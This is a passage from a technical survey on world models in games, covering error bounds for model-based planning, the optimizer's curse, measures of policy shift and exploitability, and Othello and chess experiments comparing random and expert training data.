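Instead of comparing how often positions occur, one can compare how often the training and test policies choose different moves. The 2022 survey gives a bound of this type for one player, with one term for the model's error on the training data and another for the distance between the two policies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended it to several players in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, which introduced a method called AORPO. In their setting, player i learns a model of the rules and a separate model of each opponent j, which predicts that opponent's moves. For player i's expected return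 η in the real game and η̂ in the model, they prove

$$|\eta - \hat\eta| \le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_i + 2\sum_j \varepsilon_j + \sum_j \hat\varepsilon_j\Big) + 2\varepsilon_i + 2\sum_j \varepsilon_j + \sum_j \hat\varepsilon_j\right]$$

The largest reward for one move is r_max. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so roughly 1/(1 − γ) moves matter. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues scale returns by 1 − γ, so no return exceeds r_max.

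| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ε_m | Error of the rules model in games between the training policies |
| ε_i | Difference between player i's training and test policies |
| ε_j | Difference between opponent j's training and test policies |
| ε̂_j | Difference between opponent j's actual policy and the model of it |

The rules error is averaged over the training games at the time step where that average is largest. Each of the other three terms is the share of probability that falls on different moves, in the state where that share is largest. Differences between training and test policies count double because the proof changes the policies twice, once in the real game and once in the model.

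With γ = 0.95, about 20 moves matter. A 1% error in the rules model then adds 0.38 r_max to the bound, a 1% error in one opponent model adds 0.40 r_max, and a 1% change in one player's policy adds 0.80 r_max. Two returns cannot differ by more than 2r_max, so the bound becomes useless once one player changes 2.5% of its moves. Replacing a random player who has four moves with one who always picks the best is a 75% change. In seven-player Diplomacy, a 1% error in each of the six opponent models would add 2.4 r_max, which is enough to make the bound useless without any change in policy.

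The AORPO bound is therefore suited to gradual changes, as when a program improves a little between rounds of self-play. More data cannot remove its terms for changed policies, whereas the density-ratio bound shrinks to zero as the training error does, as long as C is finite.

Zhang and colleagues use a second bound, for short rollouts that start from recorded states, to decide how many steps to use each opponent model for. If the longest rollout is ten steps and the models of two opponents have errors of 2% and 10%, their method, AORPO, uses the first model for all ten steps and the second for only two. For the other eight steps, it asks the real second opponent for its moves. In a cooperative navigation task, AORPO performed as well as always asking the real opponents, with fewer exchanges between the agents. It also avoided the drop in performance seen when the opponent models supplied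 every move. But the method needs opponents that it can ask for moves, which an archive of old games does not provide.

### How planning selects the errors

The bounds above take the test policy as given. But a planner chooses its policy by comparing the model's predictions, so it tends to pick moves that the model overrates.

Suppose a player compares ten moves that are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.31, so the move the player chooses is usually worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. As *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out, the average overestimate grows with the number of options, from 0.17 with three moves to about 0.41, or roughly twice the standard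 deviation, with 30.

In this example the player loses nothing, because all the moves are equally good. Chen and colleagues give an example where the choice does matter. One option is worth 1 on average and appears in every record except the last, which contains the other option, worth 0 on average. Each recorded result has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A player who picks the option with the higher recorded average chooses the wrong one at least 7.5% of the time, however many records there are, and the figure approaches 16% as the number of records grows. The data cover the best option almost perfectly, and C for the optimal policy is very close to 1, but the mistake comes from the other option, which has only one record.

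*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) proves a bound on how much worse the planner's policy can do than any other policy, such as the optimal one. The bound contains a density ratio for each of the two policies. The ratio for the planner's policy is harder to control because nobody knows that policy before the model exists. If the planner's policy leads to states that the training policy never visits, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, and the planner can do arbitrarily worse than the policy that collected the data. Ross and Bagnell also show that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss equals the bound in some cases.

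One experiment used a simulated helicopter that had to learn to hover. The training data came from small random variations around the desired state, from an expert controller, or from the expert with added noise. In each of two versions of the task, only one of these sources led to good control when the model was trained on a fixed dataset. Retraining the model on data from the learned policies led to good control with all three sources.

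*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives a second form of the value error in the simulation lemma, using the positions that the policy visits inside the learned model and the real values of the next states. This form shows why planning can increase the error. A planner that finds a win that exists only in the model will steer its imagined games towards it. Those games then spend much of their time in positions where the model is wrong, and a longer search has more chances to find such positions.

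In a two-player search, the opponent's turns partly offset the optimizer's curse. On those turns, the search picks the reply with the lowest estimated value for the player, so it selects underestimates. If the player has ten moves with ten replies each, all worth 0, and the estimated values after the replies have errors of 0.2, the search typically values the position about 0.14 too low.

Missing refutations are more dangerous because they always make a bad move look better. Consider a position with one move that draws and ten that lose. Each losing move has a single refutation, and any other reply lets the player win. Suppose the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting that each refutation is as harmless as the other replies. In about 40% of such positions, at least one losing move then looks like a forced win, and the search chooses it over the draw. A strong opponent benefits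 from this without knowing anything about the model, because it would play the refutation anyway.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a planner picks the best option whenever its lead over the second best is more than twice the largest error in the estimates. A draw is worth 1 more than a loss, so errors below ½ cannot make a losing move look better than a drawing one. By the tighter bound above, an error of less than 1.4% per move guarantees this over 20 moves. But the error must stay below that limit in every position, including the refutations that random players hardly ever reach.

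### Where the bounds are too pessimistic

All these bounds describe the worst case, in which a model is as wrong as possible wherever it has little data. A neural network can do better. In tic-tac-toe, for example, every move leaves the board as it was except for one added mark. A network that has learned this rule will predict the next board correctly in positions it has never seen, so its error can be zero even when the density ratio is infinite.

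Comparing the model's errors is more informative than the density ratio alone. If a model is wrong on 0.1% of moves in training and 0.2% under the test policies, its error has only doubled, whatever the density ratio is. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses coverage measures based on such error ratios and shows that they never exceed the density ratio when the set of candidate models includes the true one. Yu and colleagues similarly penalise a planner according to the estimated size of the model's error, instead of treating every unfamiliar state as equally risky.

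Some errors also don't affect the value, for example when a model puts a piece on the wrong square in a position that is lost either way. Other errors cancel, because the simulation lemma adds positive and negative terms before the bound takes their absolute values.

How far a network generalises depends on the rule. A network that has learned how a rook moves can apply this to new chess positions, but it can't work out castling from rook moves alone, so a shortage of castling examples in the training games still matters. The density ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how often positions and moves occur.

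The density ratio is also hard to calculate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the coefficient for the optimal policy depends on a policy that is still unknown, so researchers have to rely on approximate measures of coverage. But when a game is small enough for a computer to solve completely, the optimal policy is known, and researchers can directly count how often it visits each position.

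## How is the gap measured in a sequential game?

A model may predict badly against new players because they play very differently from the training players, or because it predicts poorly even when the differences are small. The error rate alone does not distinguish these explanations or show how many points are lost through the errors. A full measurement therefore covers the size of the policy shift, the model's errors under the test policy, and the resulting loss in points. Papers differ in which of these they report. For robots and similar agents, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that some papers measure the success of a policy trained inside the model, while others check whether the model's predicted success rates track the real ones.

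### How different is the new play?

The *total variation distance* compares the two visitation distributions at move h:

$$\mathrm{TV}_h = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\left|d_h^{\pi}(s,a) - d_h^{D}(s,a)\right|$$

The total variation distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the earlier game, there are four legal moves per turn, the training players move at random and the strong players always follow one line. If every line leads to a different position, the distance is 0.75 after the first move, 0.94 after the second and 0.9998 after the sixth. It barely changes after that, although random players reach the strong players' position after twelve moves far less often than the one after six. The concentrability coefficient distinguishes these cases, but it depends entirely on the single worst ratio.

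A simpler check is whether the training data contain the test policy's moves at all. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) counts a policy as covered only if the dataset contains every state and action it can reach. Datasets for large games rarely meet this standard, so the share of test moves that occur in the data is a more useful measure. But this measure gives a move that occurs once the same weight as one that occurs a thousand times. Smith and Wellman warn that a model may never learn a rare but important transition if unimportant ones dominate its training, so they ask for the two distributions to be close as well as overlapping.

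In large games, researchers often have only transcripts to compare. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, cut test and training games to the same length and counted how often the last two to six moves of a test game also ended a training game. Even similar games seldom repeat long runs of moves, so they did the same for held-out games from the training source as a baseline. This method counts a familiar board as new if the players reached it by an unusual order of moves, and it can miss that a board is new when the last few moves were common.

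When the training policy is available, multiplying its probabilities for each move in a line gives the likelihood that it would play that line. Longer lines are usually less likely, so He and colleagues ranked lines of equal length from the same state by likelihood. This ranking is useless for a uniformly random policy if every position has the same number of legal moves, because all the lines are then equally likely.

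### Errors in states, rewards and values

Researchers measure *one-step accuracy* by recording games played under the test policy, giving the model each real position and move, and comparing its prediction with what happened next. This test cannot detect compounding error, because each prediction starts from a real position. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which studies world models for testing robots, recommends judging them on long rollouts outside the training distribution rather than on short-term quality alone.

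It also matters whether predictions are scored by square or by whole position. An Othello move that flips two discs changes three of the 64 squares, so a model that copies the old board gets 95% of the squares right but never predicts the correct position.

Accuracy is similarly misleading when rewards are rare. Suppose 5% of moves earn a reward. A model that never predicts one is 95% accurate. A second model, which finds half of the rewards and wrongly predicts one on 5% of the other moves, is 92.75% accurate, but it is the only one of the two that a planner could use to find rewards. *Recall*, the share of actual rewards that the model predicts, is 0% for the first model and 50% for the second. Smith and Wellman encountered this problem in Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples, and compared their models by recall instead. A model can reach 100% recall by predicting a reward on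 every move, so it is best to report recall together with *precision*, the share of predicted rewards that occur.

*Value prediction error* measures how far off the model is over several moves. He and colleagues take a sequence of h actions, a, and add up the real rewards r and the model's predicted rewards r̂, with a discount factor γ:

$$v_h^{a}(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad \hat v_h^{a}(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}$$

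The error for a policy π is the average difference over the sequences that π plays in the real environment:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[v_h^{a}(s_t)-\hat v_h^{a}(s_t)\right]\right|$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula. If a policy plays two lines equally often, and the model predicts a loss for the winning line and a win for the losing one, the error is zero. Averaging the absolute errors of the two lines gives 2, the largest possible error. The formula can also miss mistakes if the horizon h is too short. In a board game with a single reward at the end, any h that stops before the end compares zero with zero, even if the model predicts the wrong winner.

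Any measure of the gap should also specify whose value the model should predict, because a value that is correct when both players move at random can be wrong when both play perfectly.

### Does the model know the rules?

The usual measure for sequence models is the *illegal-move rate*, the share of positions in which the model's most likely next move is illegal. Measuring it requires only the rules and some legal transcripts. An average can hide a weak stretch of the game. When Rohekar and colleagues tested an Othello model on random play, its moves were legal 95% of the time overall but only 88% after 15 moves.

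A model may also make few illegal moves because the game is easy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a Connect Four variant in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 squares high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations.

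The *compression test* checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two transcripts that lead to the same state. For example, if the squares of a tic-tac-toe board are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row, the transcripts 1-5-9 and 9-5-1 both leave X in two opposite corners and O in the centre. The model fails the test if it allows O to take square 2 after only one of these transcripts.

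The *distinction test* takes two transcripts that lead to different states and checks whether the model separates them correctly. After 1-2-5 and 2-1-5, the same squares are full, but X and O have swapped squares 1 and 2. The same six squares are open for the next move, so a test of single moves finds no difference. But the continuation 3-9-4 is legal only after 2-1-5. After 1-2-5, X's move to square 9 completes a diagonal and ends the game, so O can't take square 4. Recall here is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's predicted differences that are real.

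A model needs to pass both tests. The model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all transcripts alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

Both tests need a probability cut-off to decide which moves the model allows. Vafa and colleagues mostly used 1%. An expert-trained model might give a bad but legal move 1.1% after one transcript and 0.9% after another, and would then fail the compression test. They also checked only 30 sampled continuations per transcript, which can miss failures, so the compression scores are upper bounds. For Othello, they used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards probably come from early in the game. The tests also assume a game with a finite number of states and no chance, which excludes games with dice.

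Some researchers also train a probe, like the small network that recovered the board from Othello-GPT's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found that when chess models trained on large datasets chose an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe recovered.

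### Detours and hostile opponents

The tests described so far use positions chosen in advance. In a *detour* test, the model generates a whole game, but at each move there is some probability that the experimenter replaces the model's choice with another legal move. Vafa and colleagues used either a random legal move or the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The score is the share of games that stay legal to the end. This share falls as games get longer, even if the error rate per move stays the same.

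An unlikely move leads to a position that is unfamiliar to the model, but not necessarily one where it fails. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, playing unlikely moves was often no more effective than playing random ones. Their strongest method searches for failures directly. The attacker plays White against the model and chooses the legal move after which the model would give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the model ever chooses an illegal move.

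A single successful attack proves that the model is not *sound*, meaning that it does not always choose a legal move after a legal sequence. Because the attacker looks only one move ahead, a failed attack proves little. The result also depends on the starting position. Balogh and Jelasity first started their attacks from openings in the training data, and some models trained on strong play seemed robust. The same models were much easier to break when the attacks started from random openings.

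These methods test only whether moves are legal. A model can pass all of them and still predict the wrong winner.

### What do the errors cost?

The most direct measure of play is the share of *minimax-optimal moves*, the moves that keep the position's minimax value. Computing it requires the exact value of every position tested. The score needs a baseline because many positions are easy. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe is optimal, and when X holds two opposite corners and O the centre, four of O's six moves draw. A random player scores 100% in the first position and, on average, 67% in the second. A player with a high share can still make serious mistakes. One who chooses optimally 95% of the time, independently on each move, plays 20 moves without an error in only 36% of games.

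*Exploitability* measures how much better responses could gain against a set of policies. Write u_i for player i's expected result, π₋ᵢ for the other players' policies and b_i for player i's best response to them. Then

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\left[u_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is one player's regret. For a small example, suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. These are the results for the first player:

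| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | +1 | −1 |
| First player: tails | −1 | +1 |

Now suppose a learned model wrongly predicts a payoff of 0 when both players show heads. At the model's Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads two thirds of the time. Neither can gain by changing under the model's payoffs, so the regret computed from the model is zero.

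In the real game, the coins match in 5/9 of rounds under these policies, and the first player averages +1/9. By always showing heads, the first player would average 1/3, a gain of 2/9. By always showing tails, the second player would average 1/3 instead of −1/9, a gain of 4/9. The exploitability is the sum of these gains, 2/3. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide this sum by the number of players and would report 1/3, so figures from papers that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

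Match results can fail to show that a player is exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium player, who chooses at random, but loses every round to a player who always picks paper. In games such as chess, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a way to win.

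### Where the right answers come from

In a small game such as tic-tac-toe, a computer can easily enumerate every position. It starts from finished games and works backwards, giving each position the best value that the player on turn can reach. To get the value under fixed policies, it averages over the moves those policies make. Calculating exploitability in a game with hidden information also means going through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and impossible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

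Exact answers also exist for some larger games, but not always for every position. The 2007 solution of checkers proves that the game is a draw from the start and shows how to secure it. It does not give the value of every position that two weak players might reach. Chess endgame tablebases list the result of every position with up to seven pieces, except those with castling rights, but they do not cover openings.

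For other chess positions, researchers can use a strong engine. Its evaluations are estimates, so they should check whether their conclusions change when the engine searches longer. The evaluations are also based on good play, so they are the wrong reference for a game between two beginners. To estimate the value of such a game, researchers have to play it out many times with the actual policies. With results between −1 and +1, an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

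When researchers can't compute an exact best response, they can train an approximate one. They fix one player's policy and train an opponent to beat it in the real game. The trained opponent can't do better than the best response, so, apart from sampling error, its result is a lower bound on exploitability. In one large version of poker, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a player who always calls. It won 1.61 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game, while the best response wins 2.33. An older method, which combines a shallow search with a poker rule of thumb, won 2.31. Against a random player, the trained opponent won 8.71 and the older method won 5.69, out of a possible 8.80. Since each result is a lower bound, it makes sense to try several methods and keep the highest result.

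Nguyen and Wellman use trained responses to check equilibria found inside a learned model. They train new opponents in the real game, add them to the strategies from the model, and replay every pairing there 1,000 times. A player's estimated regret is the most the player could gain by switching to one of these strategies. They also measure how far the model's predicted payoffs are from the real ones. In their bargaining game, the most cautious settings made these predictions more accurate but did not give the lowest regret.

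### A grid of training and test policies

A good experiment varies both the training policy and the test policy. The results form a grid, where each row is a model trained on one policy or a mixture, and each column is a test policy. At least one test policy should be absent from all the training data. Smith and Wellman, for example, tested seven models on 16 pairs of policies, built from three policies used in training and one held out.

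Each cell needs two numbers, model error and playing loss. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that performance in the real environment is the most faithful test of a model but gives little information about specific failures. To measure model error, researchers record games under the test policy and test every model on the same positions from those games. He and colleagues took separate positions for each model, so they could compare errors within a row of their grid but not between rows.

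The playing loss is the best response's average result against the test policy in the real game, minus the average result of a planner that uses the model. The planner should get the same amount of search with every model. Measuring the model's error in the planner's own games is also useful, because the planner may steer towards positions that the test players never reach.

The safe-or-risky game is simple enough that such a grid can be calculated exactly. The safe move draws, and the risky move wins unless the opponent finds the one refutation. Each row is a joint-system model trained against opponents who find the refutation 25%, 60% or 100% of the time. Each cell gives the error in the risky move's value, followed by the playing loss.

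| Training opponent | Test: 25% (random) | Test: 60% | Test: 100% (perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 1.5 / 1 |
| 60% | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 |
| 100% (perfect) | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

An error of 0.8 causes no loss here because the planner still makes the right choice, while an error of 0.7 causes a loss of either 0.2 or 0.5.

For a fair comparison, each model should be trained on the same number of moves, because some policies play longer games than others. Smith and Wellman gave each model one million transitions. Datasets with equal numbers of moves can still differ in variety. Two deterministic players, for example, repeat the same game, so studies should also report the number of distinct positions. Repeating the experiment with more data helps identify the cause of an error. If errors under a new test policy shrink as the dataset grows,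 missing data is a likely cause. If they level off while errors under the training policy vanish, the model has probably learned the training opponent's habits.

Game length needs a similar control. Suppose a model makes one error in a 10-move game and none in a 90-move game. Its error rate is 1% over all moves, but 5% if we average the two games' error rates. *One Life to Learn* (2025) averages within each test scenario first, so that long scenarios do not dominate the score. Evaluations should also report errors by move number and separate out games longer than any in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity trained on chess games of up to 150 moves, and many of their models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point.

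## Does random play or expert play teach a sequence model the rules better?

Othello experiments in 2022 and 2024 supported the expectation that random games teach a sequence model the rules better than expert games, since random games contain every kind of legal move, including terrible ones, while expert games contain mostly good moves. Chess experiments in 2026 seemed to show the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the amount of data, the length of the games and what counts as a mistake.

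### Othello-GPT and the amount of data

Li and colleagues trained one Othello-GPT on 20 million random games and another on about 112,000 championship games. They tested each network on new games of the kind it had trained on, checking whether the move it predicted as most likely was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

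Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games, none of which opened on C5, to check that the first had not just memorised transcripts. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%. If the test games were a normal mixture of openings, the rate after C5 could not have been much above 0.08%, even if every error occurred there. The training players never open on C5, so the density ratio is infinite in this test, yet the network generalised almost perfectly. However, the missing games were also random, so the test does not show what happens when strong players replace random ones.

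The comparison between the two original networks has two weaknesses. One network had nearly 180 times as many games as the other, and each was tested on different games. Yuan and Søgaard varied the number of training games, which helps with the difference in data. These are their error rates for GPT-2, a small language model, when they trained it from scratch:

| Training games | Championship | Random |
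|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Full championship set | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| Full random set | – | under 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games, all seven language models tested made fewer errors with championship games than with random ones. Training on 2 million random games still gave a higher error rate than training on the full championship set. The near-perfect result of the original random-play network therefore depended on its very large dataset.

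Yuan and Søgaard trained and tested each model on the same kind of game, so this result does not show that championship games teach the rules better. Expert games are more predictable. To make a legal prediction in one, a network only has to find one move that a strong player might make, often in a familiar position. Random games soon reach boards unlike any in the training data.

### Detours from expert play

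Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two networks. In the compression test, which uses pairs of transcripts that lead to the same board, the random-play network scored 0.98 and the championship network scored 0.00. In the distinction test, the random-play network had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00, while the championship network had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27.

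These scores favour the random-play network in two ways. The test boards came from random games, so only the championship network was tested under a policy shift. The 1% cut-off also penalises a good model of expert play, which should give many legal moves a probability below 1%.

The detour test needs no such cut-off. The table shows the share of games that stayed legal to the end when random legal moves replaced some of the network's moves.

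| Moves replaced | Championship network | Random-play network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

A game of Othello has about 60 moves, so at a 1% replacement rate about 45% of games contain at least one detour. The championship network failed in 34% of games. If it never failed in games without a detour, it failed in about three quarters of the games with one. Results were similar when the replacement was the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

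Rohekar and colleagues found that the championship network's moves were legal about as often on random play (95%) as in championship games (94.83%), which suggests that it knew more than how to respond to good play. This is compatible with its detour result. If each move independently has a 95% chance of being legal, a player completes 60 moves without an error in only about 5% of games, which is also the detour result at a 10% replacement rate.

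The championship network was therefore about as unreliable in real championship games as in random ones. It was reliable when it followed lines of play it chose itself, but a detour took it off those lines. Training on so few games may explain most of its failures, rather than any special difficulty with random play. By the same arithmetic, an error rate of 0.01% would leave more than 99% of games error-free, close to what the random-play network achieved.

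Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions, either for shortest paths or for random walks. When they replaced half of the turns with random legal ones, the random-walk network still produced a valid route 97% of the time, while the shortest-path network never did. The amount of data also differed here, with 91 million random walks against 2.9 million shortest paths.

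### Why expert games might hide the rules

There is good reason to expect expert games to teach less about the rules than random games do. A next-move model learns how often the training players choose each move. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a model trained on random games learns a uniform distribution over the legal moves, which amounts to a list of them. Experts almost never play terrible legal moves, so a model trained on their games gives those moves a probability near zero, as it does illegal moves.

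Suppose someone invented a version of chess in which it is illegal to leave the queen where the opponent can take it without losing a piece in return. If the experts in the training data never do this anyway, the transcripts alone could not show whether they were playing this version or ordinary chess.

This argument has a limit, because networks generalise between positions. A queen move that loses the game in one position may win it in another, so expert games can still show how queens move. A network that learns this from expert games can infer that the losing move is legal. Whether networks do so has to be tested experimentally.

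The answer also depends on whether "knowing the rules" means being sound or being complete. A sound model chooses only legal moves, while a complete one allows every legal move. A chess model that allows just one legal move in each position can be sound but is far from complete. Expert games may be enough for soundness while leaving out much of what a complete model needs. Balogh and Jelasity note that no method can be guaranteed to learn a model that is both sound and complete from samples alone, but that learning a sound one is possible under reasonable assumptions. Their attacks test only soundness, but they also measured how much the moves each model allows overlap with the full set of legal moves.

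### Chess models against a random opponent

Balogh and Jelasity trained versions of GPT-2 with 86 million parameters on several collections of chess games. Three collections contained random games, the largest with 10 million. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

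Each of the three models trained on the largest datasets chose a legal move about 99.8% or 99.9% of the time in new games of the kind it was trained on. Balogh and Jelasity then made the models play Black against various opponents, starting each game after ten moves from a training game. The table shows the results against an opponent who moved at random. The first column of percentages gives the share of games in which the model broke a rule, including by wrongly predicting that the game was over.

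| Training games | Any failure | Illegal move | Wrong ending | Average moves played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 51.8 |
| 16 million human | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50.4 |
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79.0 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65.4 |

Models trained on curated games have a much lower total failure rate than models trained on random ones. This is the opposite of the Othello result, and the amount of data cannot explain it, because the random collection had 969 million moves, about 50% more than the Stockfish collection.

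In the other columns, however, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in fewer games than the Stockfish-trained model, although its games lasted twice as long. Each model made about half of the moves in its games, so about 0.17% of the random-trained model's moves were illegal, compared with 0.47% for the Stockfish-trained model and 0.19% for the human-trained one. The random-trained model also made fewer illegal moves when both datasets had 500,000 games. That comparison is fairer, although the random games were longer and so contained 29% more moves.

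The breakdown leaves about 42 percentage points of the total unexplained for the model trained on 10 million random games, compared with 2 for the Stockfish-trained model. The unexplained share tends to be largest for models whose games lasted longest, which suggests that it consists mainly of failures after move 150, where the training games stopped and many models became unreliable. If so, much of the random-trained model's apparent weakness comes from the 150-move limit on training games rather than from poor knowledge of the rules.

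A model that plays well can presumably checkmate a random opponent before the game reaches this limit, which a model that moves almost at random cannot do. Good play therefore makes a model look more sound, even if it knows no more about the rules.

Training games that end early are a separate problem. All the random games ended according to the rules, but about 70% of the human games ended early, usually by resignation. In a separate test on games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, the random-trained model predicted the end at the right moment, and not before, 68% of the time, compared with 31% for the human-trained model and 25% for the Stockfish-trained model. Early endings can't fully explain these differences, because none of the Stockfish games ended that way.

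When the models continued the games by playing both sides, the ranking by total failures reversed. The model trained on random play failed in 26.3% of games, compared with 31.6% for the one trained on Stockfish play and 42.7% for the one trained on human play. No single figure therefore shows which data taught the rules best.

### How a narrow choice of moves hides mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on large curated datasets seem sound because they tend to produce games like those they were trained on. Such a model gives high probability to only a few strong moves, and these are usually legal.

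The same size of error can make a model's top prediction illegal if it was trained on random play but not if it was trained on expert play. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. A perfect model of random play gives each about 3.3%, so if a slightly imperfect model gives 4% to an illegal move, that move becomes its top prediction. A model of expert play might give 50% to the best move, so it can give 4% or much more to an illegal move and its top prediction will still be legal.

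Results from a different way of choosing moves support this explanation. When the models sampled from their four most likely options instead of always taking the top one, the failure rate against a random opponent rose from 14.9% to 32.6% for the Stockfish-trained model and from 10.7% to 24.6% for the human-trained one, but only from 67.3% to 70.3% for the random-trained one. The models trained on good play had many more errors among their second to fourth choices than in their first, though they still failed less often overall than the random-trained model.

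Stronger opponents found more errors. One attack chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest total probability to illegal replies. It succeeded in 99.4% of games against the random-trained model, 64.4% against the Stockfish-trained one and 48.1% against the human-trained one. No training method produced a sound model. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiments with another network design, LLaMA, and the models ranked in the same order against a random opponent, with failure rates of 70.3% for the random-trained model, 30.3% for the Stockfish-trained one and 22.9% for the human-trained one.

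They next started the human-trained model from unfamiliar positions, by playing random legal moves before the test began:

| Opening | Random opponent | Attack on the most likely illegal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The model had looked safer than it was because the original test started close to its training games. But a game that starts with 60 random moves is also further along, and later positions may be harder to track. Starting with 60 human moves instead would control for this. The 49.5% is still below the random-trained model's 67.3%, although the effect of game length makes these totals hard to compare.

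### Teaching every legal move directly

Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to assign equal probability to every legal move in each position, instead of predicting the move the player chose. A chess program supplied the legal moves. The games then determine which positions the model sees, but the model no longer learns from them to prefer good moves.

Against a random opponent, the total failure rate was 87.4% after training on random games, 91.3% after training on Stockfish games and 91.4% after training on human games. Curated games no longer had a large advantage. The totals were higher than before, but games now lasted around 130 moves on average, and many failures occurred after they passed the training limit.

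Because the average lengths were so similar, the rates of illegal moves are easier to compare. The model trained on random games was forced into an illegal move least often, at 6.2%, against 17.8% for the Stockfish-trained model and 15.1% for the human-trained one. This suggests that random games provide more useful positions for this test. But the test resembles random play on both sides, so it favours a model trained on random positions.

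Balogh and Jelasity also trained some models to report the board position as well as predict moves, using a linear probe on the network's last layer, but this had little effect. On the largest datasets, the models were hardly any sounder even though the probes identified almost every square correctly. An attack designed to confuse the probe was often weaker than letting the model choose both sides' moves.

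Balogh and Jelasity also measured which direction of change in the last layer would most improve the probe's answer and which would most improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles, so a change that most improved one would do little for the other. They conclude that the board recovered by the probe has little causal role in choosing moves.

The chess result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that changing the board encoded in Othello-GPT changes its move predictions to match. But their experiment altered activations from an intermediate layer onwards, and a network could use its representation of the board in the middle layers but not in the last one. In the random-play version of Othello-GPT, their probes got only 1.7% of squares wrong in the seventh of eight layers, but 4.6% in the eighth. For the championship version, the lowest error in any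 layer was 9.4%. The chess result is good evidence that an accurate probe does not guarantee a sound model, but weaker evidence that the network never uses a representation of the board.

### What differs between Othello and chess

One important difference between Othello and chess is how much game length depends on the players. Every Othello move fills a square, so a game cannot last more than 60 moves. In Balogh and Jelasity's collections, random chess games averaged 97 moves and human games from Lichess averaged 70. A chess model's skill also affects how long its test games last, which is hardly the case in Othello.

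The Othello and chess tests also used different opponents. In the Othello detour test, random moves could replace any move. In the chess test, the opponent moved at random but the model chose its own moves, so it could steer towards familiar positions. The Othello boards in Vafa and colleagues' other tests came from random games, while the chess tests usually began with each model's own training games.

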